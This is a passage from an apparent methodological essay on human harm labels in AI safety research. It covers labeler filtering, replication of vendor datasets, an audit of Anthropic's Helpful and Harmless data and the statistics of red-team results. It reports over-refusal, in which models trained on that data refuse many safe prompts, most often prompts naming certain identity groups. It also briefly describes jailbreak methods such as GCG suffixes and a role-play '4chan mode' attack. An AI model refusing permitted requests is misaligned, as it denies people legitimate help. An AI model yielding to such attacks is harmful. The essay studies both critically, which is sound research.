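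The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the questions and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. This result comes only from PluriHarms, which has no repeated questions, so the researchers needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the questions into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five questions, they divided the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated questions on the theme similarly, which the researchers took as a sign of stable views.

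They then split the labelers at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. A question counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from the whole pool on 17 of the 150 questions (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 questions.

The headline figure of 18.6% appears to be these two counts added together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. But a group that removes inconsistent labelers uses only the consistent half, so the relevant figure is 11.3%. The 13-point figure also overstates the effect of filtering, because it is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, and removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

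Even 11.3% would be too high for most datasets. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to put 64% of their questions at the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. If all 17 changes fell among those questions, and the borderline pairs in the example order behaved the same way, the filter would change about 350 of the 10,000 labels. That could still move a 12% harm rate by up to 3.5 points if most of the changes go in one direction.

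The filter could remove people who read each question carefully and keep those who react to the topic, because PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and dangerous questions on the same themes. Someone who gives 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods will have a high variance within that theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will have a low one. This might also explain why the "consistent" labelers gave higher harm ratings on average (the correlation between a labeler's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labelers are more permissive, but discerning labelers could also score as inconsistent on this measure. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

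Whichever explanation is right, the filter favored strict labelers even though its rule did not refer to strictness. A client could not have used demographics to predict which labelers it would remove, because age, education, politics and the other traits in the dataset explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. A vendor could apply a similar rule in good faith, accurately describe it as a consistency check, and raise the harm rate without anyone noticing.

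### Telling error from dissent

Whether a group should remove dissenting labelers depends on what it wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

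If labelers stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule them freely. In the worked example, they can remove the strict labelers if they consider the borderline replies harmless. If labelers provide evidence about a fact, such as whether two medicines are safe together, it makes sense to remove those who lack the knowledge. But if the group wants to learn what a community finds harmful, the views of the strict 30% are part of what it is trying to learn. The same is true if labelers represent the public, and a company that removed them for disagreeing would undermine its claim to have consulted the public. Coyne argues that agreement between labelers is a suitable check in the first two cases but not in the last two.

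InstructGPT's screening required candidates to match the researchers' judgments. A 16% harm rate from such a pool would be a reasonable estimate of how often a model breaks its designers' rules, but not of how often the public would consider its output harmful.

Once the role is clear, the group still has to find the careless labelers, and clear items are the best place to look. In the worked example, strict and lenient labelers both get all the clear pairs right, while someone flipping a coin gets about half of them wrong. Li and colleagues included six such questions, three plainly harmful and three plainly benign, with average ratings of 92 and 7 respectively. A vendor that scores clear and borderline items together can't tell a strict labeler from a slightly careless one when both get the same total.

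Repeated items help with the borderline cases by showing whether a labeler is consistent. In the worked example, a lenient labeler marks borderline pairs harmful with a probability of 0.3. This labeler could have firm views under which three in ten of these pairs are harmful, and would then give the same verdict if shown a pair again. Or the labeler could decide at random each time, and would then contradict the first verdict 42% of the time. Both kinds of labeler mark the same share of pairs harmful overall and have the same average agreement with colleagues.

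Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At the lower end, the example order would need 1,500 extra judgments. That is a small burden compared with the harm of misreading the result, but a client has to request the repeats before production starts.

A labeler can pass both checks and still differ from everyone else because of the guidelines. Someone who missed a correction in the chat channel will consistently apply the old rule. A group told only that a labeler was removed would not know whether that person was careless, had different values, or was the last one following version one of the guidelines. To find out, it needs the labeler's scores on clear items and repeats, the version of the guidelines they were using, and the vendor's stated reason for the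 removal. If it also has the removed labels, it can calculate the harm rate with and without them and publish both figures, 19% and 16%.

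## Whether a vendor-sourced dataset can be replicated

Even if the group published both harm rates, 19% and 16%, they would come from one round of labeling by one vendor. Another round might change either rate. Checking this requires collecting the labels again, and what the comparison shows depends on what changes between the rounds.

### Four tests

An outside team can test a labeled dataset in four ways. It can rerun the analysis on the released data, which is called reproduction. The other three ways are forms of replication. The team can have new people relabel the same items, collect the whole dataset again through the same vendor with fresh prompts and replies, or collect it again through a different vendor. Each test has all the requirements of the easier ones and at least one more.

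| Test | What the team needs in addition | If the result holds | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Every vote and the cleaning code | The published figure follows from the data | Someone made a mistake or left out a cleaning step |
| Relabel the same items | The items, the full guidelines, the screen layout and a description of the labelers | The result doesn't depend on those particular people | The new people differ, or some instruction is missing |
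| Recollect through the same vendor | The method for choosing prompts, the model that wrote the replies and the vendor's cooperation | The vendor's process gives a stable result | The items, the model or the vendor's process may also have changed |
| Recollect through another vendor | The first vendor's entrance test, training material, checks and reasons for removing people | The result doesn't depend on one vendor's methods | The two vendors may also work differently |

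Failed replications get harder to explain further down the table. If relabeling the example order gave a harm rate of 17% instead of 12%, the likely causes would be the labelers and the instructions. If a different vendor recollected the data and got 17%, the cause could also be the prompts, the model, the vendor's checks or, as in the ImageNet recreation, the rule for selecting items. A team that can run two tests should therefore relabel first.

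The team also has to decide in advance what counts as the same result. Suppose the same mix of strict and lenient labelers casts three new votes on every pair in the modified order with 2,000 borderline pairs. About 980 of the 10,000 majority labels would change, and about equally in both directions, so the harm rate would stay close to 18.5%. A team that cares about the rate would count this as a success, but a team that trained a safety filter on the labels would learn that about one in ten could easily have been the opposite.

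Collecting the labels again through the same vendor can be too easy a test of replication. If the vendor assigns the same labelers, the second round partly measures how consistent they are with their own earlier labels, and the team can't detect this unless each labeler keeps the same ID number across orders.

Replicating a dataset can also be impossible because the model used to collect it has since changed. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of that name, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected in weekly batches. Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model, and Meta also varied the setting that controls how random the answers are. It then collected new comparisons using the latest version before each further round of training. A second team would need the variants and settings for every week, not just the final model.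 It would also have to leave out all pairs in which the labeler preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, as Meta did because its researchers believed that people would prefer safer answers.

### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, planned to have several laboratories repeat the same human evaluations to learn what makes the results repeatable. They call this reproduction, but under the definitions used earlier it is replication, because it requires new judgments. They searched papers published between 2018 and 2022 in the main NLP conference and one of the field's journals for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They removed 61, including papers that contained no human evaluation and papers whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors or more than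 about $2,000 in payments to evaluators.

Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation, so the researchers emailed the authors and received replies about 45 papers. For 16 of these, the authors couldn't send the interface or the outputs that evaluators had judged, and for eight the correspondence stalled. Twenty papers, containing 28 experiments, went forward. The researchers asked further questions about all but two of the experiments, usually over several rounds of email, and ended up with full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers. The 13% that the paper reports as usable matches these 15 papers out of 116 and leaves out the papers that were too expensive to consider.

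Belz and colleagues chose six of the experiments to repeat and found flaws or errors in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unsafe. In a blog post, *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023), co-author Reiter writes that every experiment they looked at closely had flaws. Belz and colleagues mention that they were still finding more, which may explain the difference. The team then changed its plan and decided to correct and standardize each experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new results. This can show whether a well-specified evaluation is repeatable, but it no longer tests the original result.

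Authors who lacked the information most often said that they had left the position, usually as a graduate student, and the files were gone. Some commercial groups declined for business reasons. A labeling vendor might keep files longer than a student does, so the 13% figure is not an estimate for vendor-sourced data. In most of the papers that described their evaluators, researchers had recruited them through crowdsourcing, mainly on Mechanical Turk, where researchers run the task themselves.

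Vendor orders are also harder to repeat because of labeler training and cost. None of the 28 experiments gave evaluators a training session, and only one included practice, while a vendor's labelers may have gone through an entrance test and weeks of calibration. The typical preference-data contract Lambert describes costs about $500,000, which is 250 times the limit that Belz and colleagues set.

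Original authors who have the files can make a large difference to a replication. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which describes a repeated evaluation of a system for detecting translation errors, thanks Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich for their assistance. With a vendor-sourced dataset, the person who could answer a replicator's questions may be a project manager the research group never met.

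### Tasks that researchers did repeat

Inel and colleagues looked for labeling tasks that someone had run more than once and found only a handful, which gave them nine datasets. For each one, they measured how well labelers agreed within a round, whether the combined results matched across rounds, and "cross-replication reliability", the agreement between labelers in different rounds. In a perfect replication, labelers from different rounds agree as well as those from the same round.

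| Task | Rounds | Agreement within a round (1 is perfect) | Combined results across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the concepts relevant to a news video (five datasets) | Three, at least three months apart | 0.25 to 0.44 | Stable |
| Name the emotions on a person's face | Four, with labelers from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur, Budapest and an international pool | 0.13 to 0.50 | Unstable |
| Classify problems in clothing reviews | Five, a week apart | 0.20 to 0.41 | Stable |
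| Classify tweets about disasters | Five, a week apart | 0.59 to 0.72 | Stable |
| Rate how similar two words are | Three, over about 20 years | 0.50 to 0.59 | Mostly stable |

Results can be stable even when labelers often disagree, as they did in the news video tasks. The share of people who chose each concept had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 between rounds. Some of this stability may come from people who took part more than once, which the task allowed, but most of it probably comes from having 15 labelers per video. If ρ is the reliability of one person's judgment, the average of k people has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.4, roughly the agreement in the video tasks, 15 people give 0.91, close to what Inel and colleagues found.

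With three labelers per item, as in the example order, the figure would be only 0.67. The labels on individual items in a vendor-sourced dataset would therefore look much less stable, even if the second round used the same method and equally good labelers. A harm rate is less sensitive to this because it averages over thousands of pairs. The reviews and tweets are even further from a normal order, since at least 68 people labeled each one.

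The facial expression task was the only clear failure, and the only task whose labelers came from substantially different countries. Inel and colleagues attribute the result to people from different backgrounds interpreting emotions differently. That is plausible, but only two people labeled each recording. With ρ at 0.25, two people give a reliability of 0.4, so the results would probably have been unstable even if all the labelers had come from one city. A repeated round in Budapest would have helped separate the two explanations.

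The word pairs show that labels can also go out of date. The two recent rounds had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, but only 0.87 and 0.84 with the original. People in the original round rated "Maradona" and "football" as closely related, and also "Arafat" and "peace". About 20 years later, people gave both pairs very low scores. Harm labels for slang or remarks about a politician could go out of date in the same way. A second team might then blame the first vendor for labels that were reasonable when its labelers chose them.

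None of the nine datasets concerns safety, and most of the rounds used Mechanical Turk. The results are good evidence that researchers can repeat subjective labeling when they control the task and use many labelers. They provide little evidence about what happens when the vendor changes.

### A new vendor and new labelers

Meta's *Llama 2* paper reports that different platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance", so a model trained on one vendor's data may perform noticeably better than a model trained on another's. This report is useful because Meta had bought data from several sources and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

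But the passage doesn't name the vendors or give their number, the amount of data from each, the performance measure or the size of the difference. It also doesn't mention whether they all worked from the same guidelines. If Meta gave one vendor an early draft and another the final version, the difference could have come from Meta's instructions. A reader can conclude that changing vendors may matter, but can't estimate how much.

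The remark also concerns examples that labelers wrote, both the prompt and the ideal answer. Writing leaves much more room for differences in skill than choosing "harmful" or "not harmful", so harm labels may vary less between vendors. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 written examples. To check quality, the researchers compared 180 of them with the model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good, which they took as a reason to spend more of their effort on preference comparisons.

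OpenAI's test of new labelers for InstructGPT was more reassuring. It hired a second group through the same vendors, without the screening test the first group had taken, and none of them had produced training data. Both groups greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, at similar rates. The new labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group.

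OpenAI also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers they had been trained on. The gap of about three points suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. But all the labelers had passed the same screening test, so the result may not hold for a very different pool.

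The two companies' findings are compatible, because OpenAI changed the people but kept the vendors and the research team, while Meta's remark is about changing the vendor. OpenAI also asked labelers to make an easy comparison. The original labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and people with quite different standards can agree when one answer follows the request and the other ignores it. *Llama 2* shows how much the difference between answers matters. Meta's reward model for safety picked the same answer as the labelers on 94.3% of safety pairs in which they had marked one answer "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of pairs in which they saw almost no difference.

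OpenAI's test with new labelers is also weak evidence about harm. If 7% of the test prompts were sensitive, close to the share in the reward model's training data, and the new labelers had reversed the original group's preferences on all of them, the overall preference for InstructGPT would have fallen only from 85% to 80%. Labelers also marked specific problems, such as violent content, but most of these were too rare to show significant differences between the models. A second team could probably confirm that people prefer InstructGPT without knowing anything about the screening test, but it would be much less likely to get the same judgments of sensitive content, which the screening test was partly designed to improve.

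### When the vendor is no longer available

Replication assumes that a vendor is still willing to do the work. In 2022, OpenAI published research on a filter that detects hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and released 1,680 labeled test items, which anyone can relabel. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to the vendor Sama, starting in November 2021, to help build a tool of this kind. It isn't clear whether Sama produced any of the released labels.

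According to TIME, Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project to collect disturbing images. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content. Since then, nobody has been able to collect the data again through the same vendor, regardless of what documents OpenAI kept.

TIME also described a labeler who was unsure whether a story counted as sexual violence, because a character who had not consented at first later seemed to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document TIME saw contained no reply. If they answered in a call or a separate message, a new vendor would have to decide the question again and might decide it differently.

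Replication also becomes harder when a client leaves its vendor. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal. Scale had supplied some of the labelers for InstructGPT, so OpenAI can no longer repeat its test of new labelers through its usual suppliers. It could presumably still place a single order with Scale, but a former client has less influence over which staff work on the order and how much effort Scale puts into finding old files.

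A vendor can also stay in business while the team that did the work breaks up, as happened with Katya's first project at Mercor. According to 凤凰网, the people on it had been writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging the answers. A few days after the project ended, Mercor offered her a different job rating chatbot conversations. The company says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. If it staffed a repeat of a 300-person project at random from a pool that size, it would get, on average, only three of the original workers. In practice it would choose people with suitable skills, so the overlap might be larger, but the client would have to ask Mercor to find out.

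Mercor shows how quickly the market changes. It started in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking for experts. A group that bought its labels in 2022, before Mercor existed, may now find it the easiest place to order more.

Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ* that labeling projects are hard to repeat because researchers train and select labelers by hand and other teams struggle to rebuild the labeling screen. Their open-source platform, CROWDAQ, saves the instructions, practice questions, entrance exam and screen design together, so a later team can copy the whole project and pay for more labels.

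An exact copy of the exam settings is useful because details such as the number of attempts affect who qualifies. In one example, a candidate sees 10 questions from a set of 20, has to score above 80%, and gets three attempts. Someone with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a single attempt about 15% of the time, but would pass at least one of three about 38% of the time if the attempts were independent. A paper that gave only the pass mark would leave out the number of attempts, which more than doubles this person's chance of qualifying. CROWDAQ can't bring back the original labelers, and a managed vendor with its own software would have to agree to use CROWDAQ or to export the same information.

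### Labels made by AI models

A research group might use a language model instead of labelers, since there is then no entrance test that could be lost and no workers who could move to another project. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of NLP papers illustrates the advantages. The researchers named the model, printed the full prompt, and released their code and data. Coding 72 tasks by hand took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €88 per task. At that rate, coding all 2,667 tasks in the main audit would have cost more than €230,000. Another team can run the prompt again on the same papers, presumably for much less.

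Replicating a language model's results requires knowing what text it received and how its answers were compared, as well as the prompt and the model's name. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave Gemini the complete text of each paper, but gave the smaller open models only selected sections or a shortened version. Their rules for comparing answers treated "27.9K" and "27900" as a match, and also counted a partly correct list as a match. A team that copied the prompt but not these steps could get a different agreement score. These steps are easy to record, which is an advantage over a supervisor's advice in a chat channel.

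The model is harder to preserve. Many groups use models hosted by a provider, which can change or retire them. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that NLP authors acknowledge in their own papers, quotes a warning that GPT-4 results may be difficult to reproduce if the service changes. The study found some kind of reproducibility gap in 181 papers, about 1.1% of the total. This figure surely understates the problem, because it counts only gaps that authors mentioned.

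In January 2024, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT that many researchers had used. Anyone repeating an experiment that relied on it now has to give the same prompt to another model. This is like replacing every labeler on the same day, which rarely happens with a human workforce. A group that knows a model's shutdown date can run the old and new models on the same items beforehand and publish the difference.

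Downloading an open-weight model avoids the problem, because the group can keep the file and share it. But the best model for the job may not be available to download. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested three open-weight models and three hosted ones, and chose a hosted model because it matched the hand-coded answers best.

Even a permanent copy doesn't remove the human labelers from the method. Developers train most chat models partly on human preferences, so a model's standard for harmful answers may come from labelers whom nobody documented. That standard may also reach the model indirectly, since developers increasingly train models on data that other models generated, as Chalkidis notes. Language models also increasingly serve as judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes how researchers first used them this way to replace older automatic measures of text quality, and have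 since given them other jobs.

Suppose a vendor's labelers marked every explanation of burglary as harmful. A model trained on their labels learned this rule, and a developer used that model to label training data for a second model. If a research group then prompts the second model to "mark harmful replies", its labels could follow the vendor's rule even though no one wrote the rule down. A more detailed prompt would help because it would leave less of the definition of "harmful" to the model.

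A 2023 comparison in *Llama 2* suggests that a model with a short prompt is a poor substitute for a vendor's labelers. Meta asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, and on Meta's safety data GPT-4 agreed with the labelers 58.1% of the time. Meta's own reward model, trained on the company's labels, agreed with them 64.5% of the time, so many of the pairs must have been hard for any model to predict. GPT-4 may have done worse partly because it lacked the safety guidelines that the labelers had. Current models may do better.

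Researchers usually check how well a model judges by comparing it with people, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) notes that they increasingly use human evaluation for this purpose. Belz and colleagues point out that checking an automatic measure against human judgments doesn't show how reliable the measure is if the reliability of those judgments is unknown. In the example order, the group might buy human labels for 500 pairs, use them to choose between two prompts, and let a model label the other 9,500. If the vendor had quietly removed its lenient labelers, the group would probably choose the stricter prompt. Other teams could then rerun the model and get the same inflated harm rate every time.

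## What a safety result means when its labels are undocumented

A harm rate can be reproducible and still not measure what readers think it measures. Suppose a research group trains its model to be safer, and the harm rate in the example order falls from 12% to 4%. The group concludes in its paper that the training made the model less harmful. A vendor supplied the labels, but the paper doesn't include the labeling guidelines or any description of the labelers or the filtering.

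The argument against accepting this conclusion has three premises:

1. The conclusion is that the model has a certain property, in this case being less harmful than before.
2. The labels measure that property only if suitable people made them, under suitable guidelines and with suitable filtering.
3. Readers don't know who the labelers were, which guidelines they followed or which labels the vendor removed.

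If all three are true, the labels don't show whether the model became less harmful. It may have, and the vendor may have done everything well, but a reader has no way to check.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is true of most conclusions in safety papers, but a careful author can avoid it by claiming only that the harm rate fell from 12% to 4%. That is a claim about votes, though most readers want to know whether the model itself is less harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for red teaming. Researchers can't observe harmfulness directly, so they report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that some evaluator counts as successful.

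There is good evidence for the second premise, since labelers' backgrounds, their instructions and the vendor's filtering can each change a harm rate. Wan and colleagues' experiment suggests that the effect on a typical dataset is not small, even though people of all kinds agree about the plainest cases. They had eight automated evaluators from published papers each judge the same 1,040 replies. The replies came from two of Meta's Llama models under GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request.

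All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies, or 89%. The first author labeled every reply by hand, using written criteria, and found 48 successful attacks, 39 of which were among the 112 replies on which the evaluators disagreed. When successful attacks are rare, evaluators can agree on nearly all replies and still disagree on most of those that determine the success rate. For one model, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator.

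These evaluators were programs, and some of their disagreements came from plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements came from choices that anyone writing guidelines for human labelers also has to make. Some evaluators counted any reply that did what the user asked, while others looked for a reply that could plausibly cause harm. When a user asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The success rate also depended on the cutoff, since one evaluator's ratings from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

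The third premise is a matter of degree, since OpenAI described its screening of InstructGPT's labelers in detail and other groups publish almost nothing. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator. The review excludes most industry reports, so it can't show whether companies do better.

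### What the votes are supposed to represent

How much a missing fact matters depends on the labelers' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, in which labelers extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold some authority over the system. The examples in the table below are Coyne's, and the other two columns follow from how each role affects the choice of labelers and the checks on their work.

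| Role of the labelers | Example | What a reader most needs to know | What matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The guidelines, and how often labelers matched the designers' own answers | Labelers' age, politics and country |
| Supply evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Labelers' expertise | Whether labelers resemble the public |
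| Supply evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | How the vendor recruited labelers, whom it removed, and how the votes split | Whether labelers agreed with each other |
| Hold authority | Should the model take a position on who won the 2020 US election? | Whether the labelers were a random or representative group, and whether the company agreed to follow their decision | Labelers' expertise |

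The same omission can therefore be minor in one paper and serious in another. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences", so Coyne places their labelers in the first role. If that paper had left out the labelers' nationalities, readers would have lost little, because the researchers had selected people who judged as they did. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers mostly let labelers interpret those two words "as they see fit". Coyne reads this as asking the labelers for evidence. Because these labelers had almost no definition to guide them, who they were is one of the most important facts about the data.

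Labelers may not know whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's labelers were told to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that "harmless" could mean harmless under company policy, in the labeler's own opinion, or by community standards. If labelers interpret it differently, the data mixes several kinds of judgment. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why labelers so often disagree.

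A company can also misdescribe the labelers' role. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that a company could appear to share responsibility with experts or the public while keeping control itself. In Coyne's account the misattribution comes from the company's own design, but a managed vendor could cause it without its client's knowledge. Suppose a group wants to learn what the public considers harmful and orders a varied pool of labelers. It also sends the vendor 50 sample answers, written by its own staff as illustrations. The vendor turns the samples into a quiz and removes everyone who scores below 80%. The remaining labelers extend the staff's judgment, but the group's paper presents their votes in good faith as the public's view.

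### The audit of the Helpful and Harmless data

Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) shows how much a label's meaning can differ from its name. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They counted more than 1,000 citations of the work behind the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. The dataset differs from a typical vendor order because Anthropic recruited labelers through open platforms and released the conversations, which made the audit possible.

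Labelers created the harmless portion, about 27% of the data, by trying to provoke a model and then marking the more harmful of two replies. The other reply was labeled "chosen." Anthropic's researchers deliberately did not define harm. One labeler asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes, and the data does not record the difference in severity.

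The auditors read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labeled a random 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen replies:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group. The auditors conclude that labelers chose these replies only because the alternative was worse.

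With a sample this large, chance would rarely move any of these figures by more than about 1.5 points. The categories are a bigger source of uncertainty. Only one auditor labeled each reply, and a reply could count as acceptable only if the model declined to engage or explained the harm. An answer about alphabet soup would fail that test, although few people would call it harmful. The 43.7% may therefore be somewhat too high, but readers can notice this because the auditors published their categories.

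A reward model can still learn from a choice between two bad replies, because its formula uses only the difference between their scores. Problems arise when developers treat the chosen reply as a good one. In one common recipe, which the auditors followed, the developer first trains a language model to imitate the chosen replies, then applies direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model using the comparisons without a separate reward model. By the auditors' count, only about one in eight of the replies imitated in the first step is acceptable.

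To measure the effect, Chehbouni and colleagues took three small models that had not undergone extensive safety training and trained three versions of each: one on the helpful portion alone, one on the full data, and one on the full data minus conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal excessive caution. They generated 25 replies to each prompt and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

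| Model and training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, full data | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, identity terms removed | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full data | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, identity terms removed | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
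| OPT 2.7B, full data | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, identity terms removed | 59.3% | 21.4% |

Training on the full data made all three models refuse more unsafe prompts, but it is less clear that they learned to recognize danger. After this training, 20% of GPT-2 Large's replies contained the word "sorry", compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful portion, and many of the new replies said that the model didn't understand the question. Searching for "I'm sorry" can't separate refusals from confusion. Some of the measured safety gain may therefore come from models imitating the 44.5% of chosen replies that were unhelpful.

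The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than prompts about others. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless portion of the data and "young" in the helpful portion, so a model could learn to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful prompt. Removing conversations with such terms from the data lowered the refusal rate for safe prompts about nearly all the groups.

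Removing them also made the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts on XSTest, and Pythia refused slightly more safe ones. Part of the change may be due to having less safety data. Removing the same number of conversations at random would show how much. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about a system released in 2026.

The auditors then surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable consequence of safety. The audit suggests that some of this trade-off comes from the data, because a model can refuse a request for bomb-making help without refusing safe questions about African Americans. If Anthropic had bought these conversations under a contract that forbade their release, outsiders could have observed the refusals but would have struggled to trace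 them to the labels.

### A red team that finds nothing

A company might report that its red team made 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and never succeeded. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The company could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three attempts in 1,000 would succeed.

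If the same people made many of the attempts, the attempts are not independent, because a person who knows a good trick will reuse it and one who doesn't may fail 50 times in a row. The design effect used earlier for harm labels, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives a rough correction. With 20 people making 50 attempts each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the design effect is 10.8. The 1,000 attempts are then equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate rises to 3.2%.

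| Who made the 1,000 attempts | Correlation within a person | Equivalent independent attempts | Rough upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one attempt each | Not applicable | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 people, 5 attempts each | 0.2 | 556 | 0.5% |
| 20 people, 50 attempts each | 0.05 | 290 | 1.0% |
| 20 people, 50 attempts each | 0.2 | 93 | 3.2% |

An example shows how the bound could be so high. Suppose 14% of people know a trick that works on 22% of their attempts, and nobody else ever succeeds. Across the population, about 3.1% of attempts succeed. But a team of 20 people chosen at random has about a 5% chance of including nobody who knows the trick, and such a team would report no successes in 1,000 attempts.

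The 3.2% is an approximation that assumes a correlation of 0.2. If skill varied smoothly between people instead of depending on one trick, the same correlation would give a bound of about 1.4%. (This assumes that people's success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice.) Both figures are several times the 0.3% that a reader would calculate from the number of attempts alone. Even the company can't estimate the correlation from this test, because every attempt had the same result. It would need results from an earlier round in which some attempts succeeded.

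Real red teams can divide their attempts much less evenly than 50 each. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 people in the United States. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, on average more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. If the correlation were 0.2, the whole collection would be equivalent to about 380 independent attacks. If all 324 people had made the same number of attacks, it would be equivalent to about 1,570. Some people padded their totals by reusing a template, such as asking for an insult for some group that starts with a given letter, then changing the group and the letter.

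Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most active or most skilled attackers had distorted the comparisons between models, and found no significant effect. This makes sense because they assigned attackers to models at random, so a skilled attacker was as likely to face one model as another. But random assignment doesn't make an absolute claim, such as "fewer than 0.3% of attempts succeed", any more precise.

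Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgment. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated each attack's success on the same 0 to 4 scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the four raters was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The researchers also didn't know whether the attackers had the expertise to tell if instructions for making methamphetamine would work, so a team could report no successes because its members didn't recognize one.

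No bound covers attacks that the team never thought to try. Anthropic's staff found that the model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", but the dataset contained no such attacks. It also contained no requests for malicious code. The instructions had left the choice of topic fairly open to encourage creativity. Readers can find these gaps because the researchers released the attacks and described the instructions. If a vendor ran the red team and the client reported only "1,000 attempts, no successes", readers could not tell whether the attempts were all variations of one idea.

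### Definitions of harm that pass between datasets

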